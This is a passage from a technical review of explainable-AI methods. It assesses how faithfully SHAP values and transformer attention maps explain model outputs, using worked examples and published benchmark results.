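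The zero for x1 is harder to defend. This feature determines which of the other two features the model uses, but a reader who saw "x1: 0" would conclude that it played no part. With independent replacement, unused features always get zero, but a feature the model uses can get zero too.

Another reply is that the fault lies in the value function. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges that a critic could point to other definitions of Shapley values, and the same group later did so in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025). That paper keeps the Shapley formula and attributes the fault to the use of average outputs. It also rejects single references, and the example supports this. With the reference (0,0,0), the input (1,0,1) gets −1/2 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1/2 for x3, so x2, which the model read, gets nothing, and x3, which is irrelevant, gets a large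 positive value.

Their repair is a new value function:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise

The values for (1,0,1) are now 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and for (1,1,1) they are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Irrelevant features always get zero.

The repaired values add up to 1 and give each feature's share in guaranteeing the output, so they no longer show how much each feature changed it. How much this matters depends on the output being explained. Suppose the lender in the loan example approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. Income and tenure alone guarantee approval, so they get 1/2 each and savings get 0, which is a sensible account of the decision. But guaranteeing the exact score of 0.75 takes all three features, so each gets 1/3, and the values no longer show that savings added 0.25. A user can reduce this problem by treating nearby scores as equivalent, but must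 then justify how close the scores have to be.

The repair is also slow to compute, because it requires checking whether each of a great many sets of features guarantees the model's output, and proving this for even one set takes a long time when the model is large. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore check each set against a sample of inputs, so the guarantee holds only for that sample. The method is promising for questions about decisions, but the old value function is still more informative for questions about scores.

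### One attribution, two opposite models

People often read a positive SHAP value as advice. Kumar and colleagues show why this fails with a model that has a single feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Across the population, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the SHAP value of x is 2. The score peaks at x = 1, so any change in x would lower it, but this person might think from the SHAP value that raising x further would raise the score.

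For f(x) = 2x, the average score is also 0, and the person with x = 1 also has a score of 2 and a SHAP value of 2, but here raising x helps. With only one feature, every method that satisfies the sum rule must return 2 for both models. Any rule for deciding from the attribution alone whether to raise x will therefore be wrong for one of them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the work of Bilodeau and colleagues mentioned in the section on completeness, turns this into a theorem. It applies under these conditions:

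- The method is complete: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the reference inputs.
- The method is linear: roughly, the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, which neural networks easily satisfy. It has to contain models that behave differently near the input while their behaviour elsewhere makes up the difference, like the two above.

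The argument also requires some reference inputs to lie outside the region the question is about, because the difference can only be made up there.

Under these conditions, a test based on the attribution can do no better than guessing. If two opposite models produce the same attribution, a test that returns "yes" with probability p for one must do the same for the other, so it can guarantee a correct "yes" at most p of the time and a correct "no" at most 1 − p of the time. Flipping a weighted coin would do as well. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing a model's local behaviour, finding features it uses spuriously, and telling people how to change a decision.

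This result concerns the worst case. A method can fail for some pairs of models and still be informative about most of the models that people train. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the coefficient, and the coefficient's sign gives the direction. The two models above are also easy to tell apart without SHAP values. At x = 1 the gradient is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, and running them at x = 1.5 gives 1.75 and 3. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this last approach, which is to define the question precisely and then query the model repeatedly.

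If SHAP values are not forecasts, the best interpretation Kumar and colleagues offer is that they explain why the model gave this output rather than the average one. The average may be an odd thing to compare with. In the copied-feature example, the average output is 0.5, but no input produces 0.5. A user can choose a more natural comparison, such as the borderline applicant suggested for credit notices. But each value would still be an average over many changes made in different circumstances, only one of which an applicant could actually make.

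This reading is hardest to defend when features act jointly. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. If even one feature is missing, the expected output is 0, so every feature gets an equal share of the output. With the inputs 10, 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each feature gets 1.67, so the explanation doesn't show that the inputs differ in size. They trace the problem to Shapley's axiom of additivity, which requires the values for a sum of two games to equal the sums of the values for each. The axiom is natural for models that add up separate effects, but there is little reason to adopt it for other models. The uniqueness of the Shapley value, a large part of its appeal, depends on this axiom.

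### A test inside GPT-2

The October 2026 study of causal faithfulness compares SHAP values with interventions inside GPT-2 Small. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The steps were:

1. Split the internal values at layer 7 into 32,768 features.
2. Train two probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features. One is linear and the other is a small neural network.
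3. Calculate SHAP values for the probes' outputs, averaged over 2,000 sentences.
4. Strengthen 116 of the features, one at a time, and record how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changes.

The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and the measured effects. Importance ignores the sign of both, and direction includes it.

| | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|
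| SHAP, importance | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| SHAP, direction | −0.054 (not significant) | −0.157 (not significant) |
| Probe's own weights, direction | 0.410 | not applicable |

SHAP therefore indicated only weakly which features mattered, and it did not reliably show the direction of their effect. For the linear probe, reading off the weights worked better for direction. On the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed with each other much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but this agreement was not a sign of faithfulness.

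In a second experiment the researchers changed the text themselves, so that they knew where the change came from. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence or deleted the only opinion word from a sentence. The score is the probability that a feature whose activity changed gets a higher attribution than one whose activity didn't, and guessing scores 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2's own preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. SHAP may also have scored low on deletions because the features for the deleted word are mostly inactive afterwards, as they are in most other sentences, so it gives them little attribution.

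The first experiment is a limited test of SHAP because the SHAP values explain the probes, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of the next word. If a probe relies on a feature that GPT-2 barely uses, a correct SHAP value will not match the intervention. The mismatch is deliberate, because the study is about finding the features the language model itself uses. SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so estimation error can't explain the weak correlations. The results are evidence against using a probe plus SHAP to find out how a language model works, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribes the probe.

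Averaging over sentences also contributed to the poor result. When the researchers explained individual sentences and compared only active features, the correlation for direction on the linear probe was 0.144, which is still low but higher than the −0.311 for the averaged values. All of these results come from one layer of one small, old model on one task. When the researchers repeated the test with different random groups of 20 features, no correlation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

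### Prompts and tables

SHAP has done better on some recent tasks. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies Shapley values with a single reference to language models that read financial text. In one example, FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of such text from −1 to 1, gave 0.94 to a sentence about a company's strong earnings for the quarter and −0.04 to the neutral reference sentence. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the phrase about the quarter. They add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores.

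Chen and Guo also prove that if a word never lowers the score compared with its reference, whatever the rest of the sentence, its Shapley value can't be negative. This is because the value is an average of changes that are all zero or positive. Leave-one-out has the same property for the same reason, so this is no argument for preferring SHAP to it. But a negative value for "strong" would show that the word lowers the model's score in at least some contexts, which would be odd for a positive word.

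The most impressive result in favour of SHAP values comes from Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, who study models that answer questions about images. Such a model may answer that a banana is yellow when the one in the picture isn't, because that answer usually fits the text. Their value function measures how close the model's answer is to the one it gives from the text alone. Shapley values then show which words and parts of the image pull the answer towards the text-only one, and the researchers combine these values into a score for each answer.

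The score was tested on a benchmark for this type of error, with results pooled from nine models. The models were right 96% of the time in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores, and 15% of the time in the tenth with the highest. At detecting errors caused by the text, the score reached 0.835 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Using the score to rewrite prompts corrected 30.2% of the wrong answers, while adding a fixed neutral phrase corrected 1.9%.

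Some of this success may not depend on Shapley values. By the sum rule, the attributions for one question add up to how much more closely the model's answer matches its text-only answer when it receives the full input than when it receives an empty one. That total contains information about whether the model used the picture, however the method divides it among the words and image patches. Still, a merely plausible explanation would be unlikely to pass the tests of predicting and repairing errors.

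Speed is now less of an obstacle. KernelSHAP is too slow for inputs with over a thousand tokens, so Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network to predict the Shapley values directly. Their method needs two runs of the main model and one of the small network, and is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP with little loss of accuracy. It shifts the predictions to make them add up to the right total, so here too the sum check can't be used to detect errors.

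Some results in earlier sections are less favourable. For the largest model that Trinh and colleagues tested, the passage TokenShapley ranked highest was less useful than the other methods' top passages. On tabular data, KernelSHAP beat LIME on one faithfulness score in the comparison by Pereira and colleagues. But Hwang and colleagues found that the feature SHAP ranked highest often changed between runs on borrower records.

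An older result suggests that the estimates can be poor even for small models. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the feature rankings from the SHAP software with the exact rankings for 3,200 inputs to six models, each with six to ten yes-or-no features. The software put every pair of features in the right order for only 3.5% of the inputs. It got at most two pairs wrong for 15% of them and at most eight wrong for 70%, where a model with ten features has 45 pairs. Getting every pair right is a strict standard when some features have nearly equal SHAP values. But exact calculation is often practical with ten features or fewer, so there is little reason to accept the estimate.

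### A verdict on each criterion

SHAP passes on completeness in the sense that its values add up to the correct total. The tester should still check the total every time for DeepSHAP and for programs that sample each feature separately. SHAP fails on coverage because a feature can help decide the output and still get a value of zero. A lender should not tell an applicant that a factor played no part just because its SHAP value was zero. Changing that factor in the application, alone and together with others, is a better test.

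Whether SHAP values are faithful depends on how they are interpreted. They faithfully describe how the gap between a given output and the background average divides among the features, given the value function and the Shapley rule, but they do not faithfully predict what happens when somebody changes one feature. Using more samples would not fix this. In a model that adds up separate effects, the two interpretations largely coincide, which is why SHAP works well there. The more a model's output depends on combinations of features, the less you can infer from a SHAP value about the effect of changing any one feature.

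Exact SHAP values pass the consistency test when the model and background rows are fixed. Estimates from random background rows are stable on some datasets but not others, so the tester has to repeat the run to check. For tree models, the best choice is TreeSHAP with a fixed set of background rows, published with the values.

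## Whether attention maps pass

An attention map requires almost no extra computation, because a transformer calculates the attention weights anyway. Huang and Chan needed 0.31 seconds per film review to get one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Value zeroing, which blanks out words and reruns the model each time, took 45 seconds. The weights are also numbers the model uses, unlike the sampled estimates that many SHAP programs return. But they describe only one step of a long calculation, and people usually treat them as an explanation of the whole calculation.

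### How attention works

A transformer holds a vector for each position in its input, where a position is a word or piece of a word in a text, or a patch of an image. An attention head updates the vector at one position with information from the others. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, set out the calculation:

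1. Multiply every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine which positions exchange information, and values are the information itself.
2. Take the dot product of the updating position's query q with each key k(i), and divide by √d, where d is the length of a key.
3. Turn these scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1.
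4. Multiply each value v(i) by its weight and add up the results.

In symbols,

weight(i) = exp( q·k(i) / √d ) / Σ exp( q·k(j) / √d )

head output = Σ weight(i) × v(i)

An attention map shows the weights from step 3 but not the values from step 4. Suppose a head gives the words "the" and "superb" scores of 2.2 and 0, which become weights of 0.9 and 0.1. At a weight of 1, the value for "the" would change the model's output by 0 and the value for "superb" would raise it by 2. The contributions are then 0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the map highlights "the" even though only "superb" affected the output.

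The weight also doesn't predict how deleting a word changes the output. The weights must add up to 1, so deleting "the" raises the weight of "superb" from 0.1 to 1 and the output from 0.2 to 2. If the output is 0 with both words deleted, the attributions are as follows:

| | "the" | "superb" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Contribution at these weights | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
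| Leave-one-out | −1.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Shapley value | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

So "the" has a large negative effect in this head, because it takes weight away from the other word. The map doesn't show that either.

### Many heads, many layers

Real transformers have hundreds of heads. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so a single sentence produces 672 tables of weights. Anyone who draws one map has to pick a table or average them. Averaging counts every head equally, although some matter much more than others. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies that switched off heads one at a time. They found that some heads with high average weights were dispensable and some with lower weights were essential.

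Layers cause a different problem, because after the first layer the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. Suppose a head in layer 2 gives position A a weight of 0.9 and position B a weight of 0.1. In layer 1, A's vector took 0.8 of its content from B and 0.2 from A, while B's vector came entirely from B. Tracing the weights back to the words gives A 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and B 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82. A heat map of layer 2 would highlight A, although most of the weight traces back to B.

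Attention also concentrates on the first few positions of a text, whatever they contain, a pattern known as the attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, observed this while measuring how weights shrink with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on a position 80 tokens back was 90% lower than on one 5 tokens back, but at exactly 100 tokens back it jumped to 3.7 times the 5-token figure. They attribute the jump to their sampling, in which a position 100 tokens back could be the start of the text. A reader who treated such weights as measures of importance would greatly overestimate how much the first word matters.

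### The weights do not add up to the output

Attention weights fail the sum check from the section on completeness. They total 1 for every input, whether the model outputs 0.02 or 0.98. Multiplying them all by the difference in output would make the total correct, but this would be as uninformative as crediting the whole difference to the first feature.

Attention weights also don't show whether a word raised or lowered the output. If the second word were "dreadful", with a value that lowered the output by 2, its weight could still be 0.1. The weights aren't specific to a class either. An image classifier uses the same weights to compute the scores for all its classes, so a picture of an espresso next to a baboon gets one attention map to explain both answers.

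Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, but attention flows can. Attention flows are calculated by treating the layers as a network of pipes whose widths are the attention weights, and finding the largest possible flow from each word to the output. However, these Shapley values divide up the flow of attention, so their total is still not the change in the model's output.

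An attention map covers every position the head can draw on, but this coverage is useless because the formula in step 3 never returns exactly zero, so every such position gets some weight. The map also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and transform each position's vector separately.

### The debate of 2019

Attention weights might still track importance well enough in practice. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether they do. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They trained it on film reviews, news, hospital discharge notes, question answering and other tasks.

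They argued that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance if the weights are a faithful explanation. They compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They repeated the gradient comparison on a simpler model that processes each word separately, so that information from different words isn't mixed before the attention layer.

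| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Simple model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (negative) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes (absent) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Across all tasks, the LSTM's correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. A τ of 0.40 means 70% of pairs are in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Jain and Wallace rightly don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, since two correct attributions can disagree completely, as the loan model showed. But those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. The simple model's much higher correlations also suggest that mixing is the main cause of the LSTM's lower ones.

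In the other half of the paper, Jain and Wallace test whether different weights would have led to a different output. They froze the rest of the trained model and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, shuffling changed the model's score by a median of 0.006. The original weights, which focused on the word "waste", gave a score of 0.01, and so did other weights concentrated on "was". Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for a large share of the texts.

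Changing the weights has little effect on the output when the values are similar. If both values in the two-word example raised the output by 2, the output would be 2 with any weights. An LSTM spreads information from the whole text over every position, so the values may end up similar. The main exception fits this explanation. For patients whom the model labelled diabetic, changing the weights changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the notes determine the label and the other words can't replace them.

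Serrano and Smith published *Is Attention Interpretable?* the same year. Kadem and Zheng report that it also found that high weights were an unreliable guide to which words mattered, and that removing heavily weighted words often changed little.

### What the reply showed

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with the same parameters for every text, and its other layers learned to work with those weights. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and picked new weights for each text separately. An average film review has 179 words, and the new weights only had to match the model's single output number, so it would have been surprising if they had found no alternative. Nobody had shown that a model could learn to produce such weights.

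Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the demand that an explanation be unique. Attention might be one explanation of an output without being the only one.

They proposed four tests, and ran them on the yes-or-no classification tasks:

- Fix all the weights at the same value and retrain. If accuracy holds up, the task didn't need attention, and nothing about the weights can be concluded from it.
- Train the model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary without anyone trying to change them.
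- Hand the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation, as fixed guides to how much each word should count, and measure its accuracy.
- Train a complete second model, called an adversary, to match the original's outputs on all texts with weights as different as possible.

The table gives F1 scores for the first and third of these, with the adversary's weights included among the guides.

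| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
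| Simple model, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Giving every word equal weight lowered the LSTM's score by less than 0.01 on two news tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks as test cases. On the remaining tasks, the simple model scored higher with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It also scored much higher with the LSTM's weights than with the adversary's, except on anaemia. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words predict the label.

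That is weaker than showing that attention is faithful, though. Like ROAR, the guide test trains a new model, so it provides little evidence of how the LSTM used the words. The adversaries that served as guides were also fairly extreme. On the diabetes data, the adversary's F1 score had already dropped to 0.690, so its weights were bound to look worse.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models partly support Jain and Wallace. On every task, they could train a model whose F1 scores were on a par with the original's and whose predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average, but whose attention weights were clearly different. The average distance between the two sets of weights was 0.41 to 0.51, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Training such models took more effort than the text-by-text search had suggested, and it was hard to do at all for patients labelled diabetic. Still, two models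 can give nearly the same answers with quite different attention maps, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make anyone who wants one faithful reading from the weights cautious.

The results so far are for recurrent classifiers with one attention layer. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked the narrower question of whether the largest weights in similar models go to the vectors that contain the most information about the output. With an LSTM and additive attention, the older formula that the 2019 papers mainly used, the rankings by weight and by information agreed consistently. The dot-product formula, which transformers use, did worse. When several weights were close together, their order meant little. Even the agreement found with additive attention applies only to the vectors that enter the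 attention layer, which after an LSTM no longer correspond to single words.

### Transformers since then

Eggen and colleagues scored attention on BERT. They averaged the attention weights across all layers and heads, using the weights from the classification position, a special position whose final vector feeds the classifier. On film-review sentences, these averages reached a comprehensiveness of 0.134, against 0.070 for random scores and 0.219 for SHAP. Weights between words reached only 0.098, so the score depends a lot on which attention weights are used.

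The best evidence for current language models comes from Huang and Chan's corrected soft-masking test, which fixes how much of the text each method keeps. They used attention from the last layer only. Higher is better for every number in the table.

| Model | Score | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | comprehensiveness | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sufficiency | 0.493 | 0.427 |
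| Mistral 7B | comprehensiveness | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| Mistral 7B | sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.365 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.510 |

Attention lost to random numbers in the first row because of BoolQ, where every method had suspiciously high scores on this model. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.567 on that model and random scores average 0.502, which puts attention practically level with value zeroing at the top of the eight real methods. On Mistral, attention nearly ties with random scores mostly because of short film-review sentences, where random scores beat every real method, so this result also reflects the test more than it reflects attention.

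On the 70-billion-parameter model, attention had the best sufficiency of the seven real methods tested and the second-best comprehensiveness. It also beat random scores by a wide margin on both small models in the older deletion and insertion tests. On Mistral, it was the best method for finding words whose removal flips the answer.

The 2019 slogan therefore doesn't fully apply to these models. Last-layer attention contains information about which words matter, and on some tests it contains about as much as methods that need more computation. But when Huang and Chan froze the attention pattern and masked only the words' content, five of the seven other real methods scored slightly higher than attention on sufficiency for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They conclude that some heavily weighted words have little effect on the output, as the example of "the" and "superb" would suggest.

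### Turning attention up

If attention weights caused the behaviour that people attribute to them, raising the weight on some words should increase those words' influence. Dangal and Shakya tested this with function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation. They had some reason to expect a benefit, because at most distances, replacing prepositions had hurt one of their models, OPT-1.3B, more than replacing other words had. They added a constant of up to 2.0 to the score of every function word before step 3, in all layers and heads, and confirmed that the average weight on these words rose by 16% to 24%.

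GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B got slightly better at using context 10 to 30 tokens back and slightly worse at longer distances, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than drives it. In their view, function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions.

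These are base models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in weight only for words five tokens back, while several of the null results concern words 40 or more tokens back. The rise is also oddly small. Adding 2.0 to a score multiplies the weight by 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The formula in step 3 gives an increase of about 20% if function words already had around four fifths of the weight, which would leave little room for any effect. Later layers may also have compensated. The experiment is good evidence against this crude way of improving models, but weaker evidence about whether a particular weight on a particular word matters.

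They also argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model can pick the right name out of four invented ones after a gap. Their main evidence is that OPT-1.3B scored 84% with an 80-token gap, while LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 58.5%. But attention also fell less in OPT (82% against 90%), so this comparison fits the view they reject. A better argument is that both models improved as the gap grew, even though their attention weights shrank. However, a longer gap also put more space between the competing facts, which may have helped the models.

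### Repairs

**Rollout** accounts for mixing across layers by averaging the heads in each layer and multiplying the layers' tables together, which is the calculation that gave word B 0.82 earlier. A transformer also adds each position's old vector to its new one, so rollout adds the identity matrix to every table to represent the old vector. If A's vector in layer 1 is half old and half new, A keeps 0.6 of itself, and the weights in layer 2 trace back to A for 0.54 and to B for 0.46, so A now leads instead of B. The half-and-half split is a convention, since the real proportions depend on the sizes of the vectors. Rollout still ignores the values, so its scores have no sign and aren't specific to a class.

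**Relevance propagation** starts with the model's output for one class and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it at each step among that step's inputs so that the total stays the same. Sarpong and Commey call this a conservation rule. Attention makes this difficult because a head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input, so someone has to decide how to split the credit for the product, as with income and tenure in the loan model. AttnLRP, a 2024 version, adds rules for such products and for other operations that earlier versions handled badly. Its maps can include positive and negative scores and are specific to a class, but they depend on these rules.

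**Weights combined with gradients** bring the values back in. The gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight shows how much the output would change if that weight grew. In the two-word example the gradients are 0 and 2, so multiplying them by the weights gives 0 and 0.2, exactly the contributions that the map missed. In a deep network this is only an approximation. Eggen and colleagues tested it on BERT with the weights from the classification position. These are the comprehensiveness scores:

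| | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Weights alone | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Weights × gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The gradients improve attention maps a lot, bringing them roughly level with SHAP, and require one forward and one backward pass through the model. SHAP kept a small lead on sufficiency for all three datasets. Eggen and colleagues present their scores as Shapley values, but in this version they define the worth of a set of words as the sum of the words' individual scores, so the Shapley calculation just returns those scores. They also set negative gradients to zero, which discards the sign, so the scores can't be expected to add up to the correct total. Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM multiplies weights, values and gradients together and discards negative results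 in the same way.

A simpler repair has done surprisingly well in vision models. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that rollout blurs its maps by averaging heads too early. They multiply the layers separately for each head, keep only the weights well above that head's average, and then combine the heads. A second version first multiplies the weights by their gradients for one class.

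A test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs compared the effect of removing the highest-ranked patches first with the effect of removing the lowest-ranked first. A larger gap is better. AttnLRP scored 8.69, the filtered map with class gradients 8.33, and the filtered map without them 8.05. Plain rollout reached at most 7.90, and a random map scored 0.02. On a set of photographs of Mexican buildings and a set of busier scenes, the filtered map with class gradients narrowly beat AttnLRP.

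Scores varied between images by more than most of these gaps, so the ranking of the top methods is uncertain. Filtering gives a modest gain over plain rollout, and some of that gain may come from the filtered maps' sharper shape, because a map's shape can improve its score on removal tests regardless of what the model did. All the attention-based maps are far from random, and the filtered one takes 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 0.09 for AttnLRP.

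### A verdict on each criterion

Raw attention fails on completeness. Its weights always sum to 1, whatever the model's output, and they don't show whether an input counts for or against a prediction, or which class it affects. Rollout has the same three faults. Relevance propagation is the only repair here designed to give scores with the correct total, and a tester should check that total against the model's output. Attention weights multiplied by gradients fail this check if the program sets negative values to zero.

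As with SHAP, whether an attention map is faithful depends on the claim it is used to support. A map can show exactly that a head drew 90% of its weight from one position, but concluding that the word there is responsible for the output is a guess. Such guesses are usually better than chance and sometimes as good as the results of methods that need more computation. A raw map can suggest which words to investigate, but testing their effect requires removing or changing them and rerunning the model. When gradients are available, there is little reason to show the attention weights without them.

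Attention maps pass the easiest consistency check, because the same model gives the same weights for the same input every time. They fail when compared across models that make similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models gave nearly the same predictions as the originals with very different weights, and for patients without diabetes, just restarting the training rearranged the map. Small changes to an image disturb the maps less. On the photographs of buildings, Ayyar and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 1.8 for the filtered map and 2.3 for rollout, against 6.1 for AttnLRP, where lower is steadier. But the filtered map and rollout don't depend on the class being explained, so they would also stay the same in some cases where the explanation should change.

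## The gap between readable and accurate explanations

Few people test the explanations they receive. A loan applicant or a judge reads an explanation and decides whether it makes sense, which is a judgement of its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausibility from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, because an explanation can have either without the other. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is widest when a model works in a way that no person would.

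Bastings and colleagues trained BERT to classify film reviews by an invented marker word. A person asked which words make a review positive would choose "superb" or "moving", but a faithful explanation of the model would name the marker. An explanation that named "superb" would match the person's choice but misreport how the model classified the review.

Comparing an explanation with human judgment is more informative once other tests have shown that the explanation is faithful. Suppose a faithful heat map of a skin-cancer classifier highlights the ruler that doctors place next to suspicious moles. A dermatologist would never mark the ruler, and because the heat map is faithful, the mismatch reveals a fault in the model.

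### How clear explanations came to be inaccurate

Researchers chose explanation methods for clarity before they had good ways to measure accuracy. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) traces this history for heat maps. The plain gradient gives a speckled map, and later methods made it look cleaner by averaging maps from noisy copies of the input, multiplying by the input or discarding negative signals. Researchers judged the results by eye because, as the paper that introduced SmoothGrad explained, there was no correct map to compare them with.

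Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines that are easy to read but can be inaccurate. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights, these outlines stayed the same, while the speckled gradient map changed, as an accurate explanation should.

Plausibility also benefits whoever gives the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* says people explain things for several purposes, including teaching, assigning blame and persuading. It treats plausibility as something the explainer has an incentive to pursue, and concludes that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue. For example, a lender whose model relies on race or gender would benefit from explanations that name acceptable-looking factors instead.

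### What human-agreement scores measure

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, rated six explanation methods on five transformer models that classify text. They used four measures, which they call human-reasoning agreement, robustness, consistency and contrastivity. These are the results for five of the methods on long film reviews, with the largest model, DeBERTa-xlarge.

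| | Human agreement (higher is better) | Robustness (lower is better) | Consistency (higher is better) | Contrastivity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.9685** | 0.0092 | 0.9895 | 0.5766 |
| SHAP | 0.6625 | 0.2139 | 0.9775 | 0.5448 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.6497 | 0.0367 | −0.9749 | 0.3641 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.1984 | 0.9124 | 0.9887 | **0.9371** |
| Attention | 0.0653 | **0.0073** | **0.9999** | 0.0384 |

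Mersha and colleagues also average the four measures with equal weights, and LIME comes first in nine of their ten combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that LIME is a reliable choice, but whether that follows depends on what each measure tests.

For human agreement, three machine learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts from each dataset. The score for one text is the average precision:

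AP = Σ P(k) × rel(k) / n, summed over k = 1 to n

Here n is the number of words in the list, rel(k) is 1 if the explanation and the experts have the same word at rank k and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k ranks that match. In an example from the paper, the experts rank the words of a glowing review as "fantastic", "fascinating", "absolutely", "delightful" and "movie", and the explanation swaps the last two. By the formula, this explanation scores (1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6.

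LIME's score of 0.9685 is surprising because the formula is strict. With lists of five words, the highest score short of a perfect match is 0.8, so LIME would have to reproduce the experts' exact ranking for at least 85 of the 100 reviews. LIME works from random samples, and two people ranking the words of a long review would rarely agree that closely.

Even if the figure is right, it measures plausibility, since it shows that LIME's readers would have picked nearly the same words themselves. The calculation never runs the model, so a program that ignored the model and copied the experts' lists would score a perfect 1.

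The results for models of different sizes support this reading. From the smallest model to the largest, LIME's agreement with the experts on film reviews rose from 0.88 to 0.97, while relevance propagation's fell from 0.64 to 0.20. A faithful method should agree with people more if larger models rely on more human-like evidence, and less if their evidence is less human-like. Because the two methods moved in opposite directions, they can't both be tracking such a change.

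Robustness is the average change in the words' attributions after a small edit to the text. Like max-sensitivity, it leaves out the change in the model's output, so it rewards constant explanations. The formula also doesn't put the methods on one scale, so dividing all of a method's attributions by ten would make it look ten times as robust, even though the explanation would be the same.

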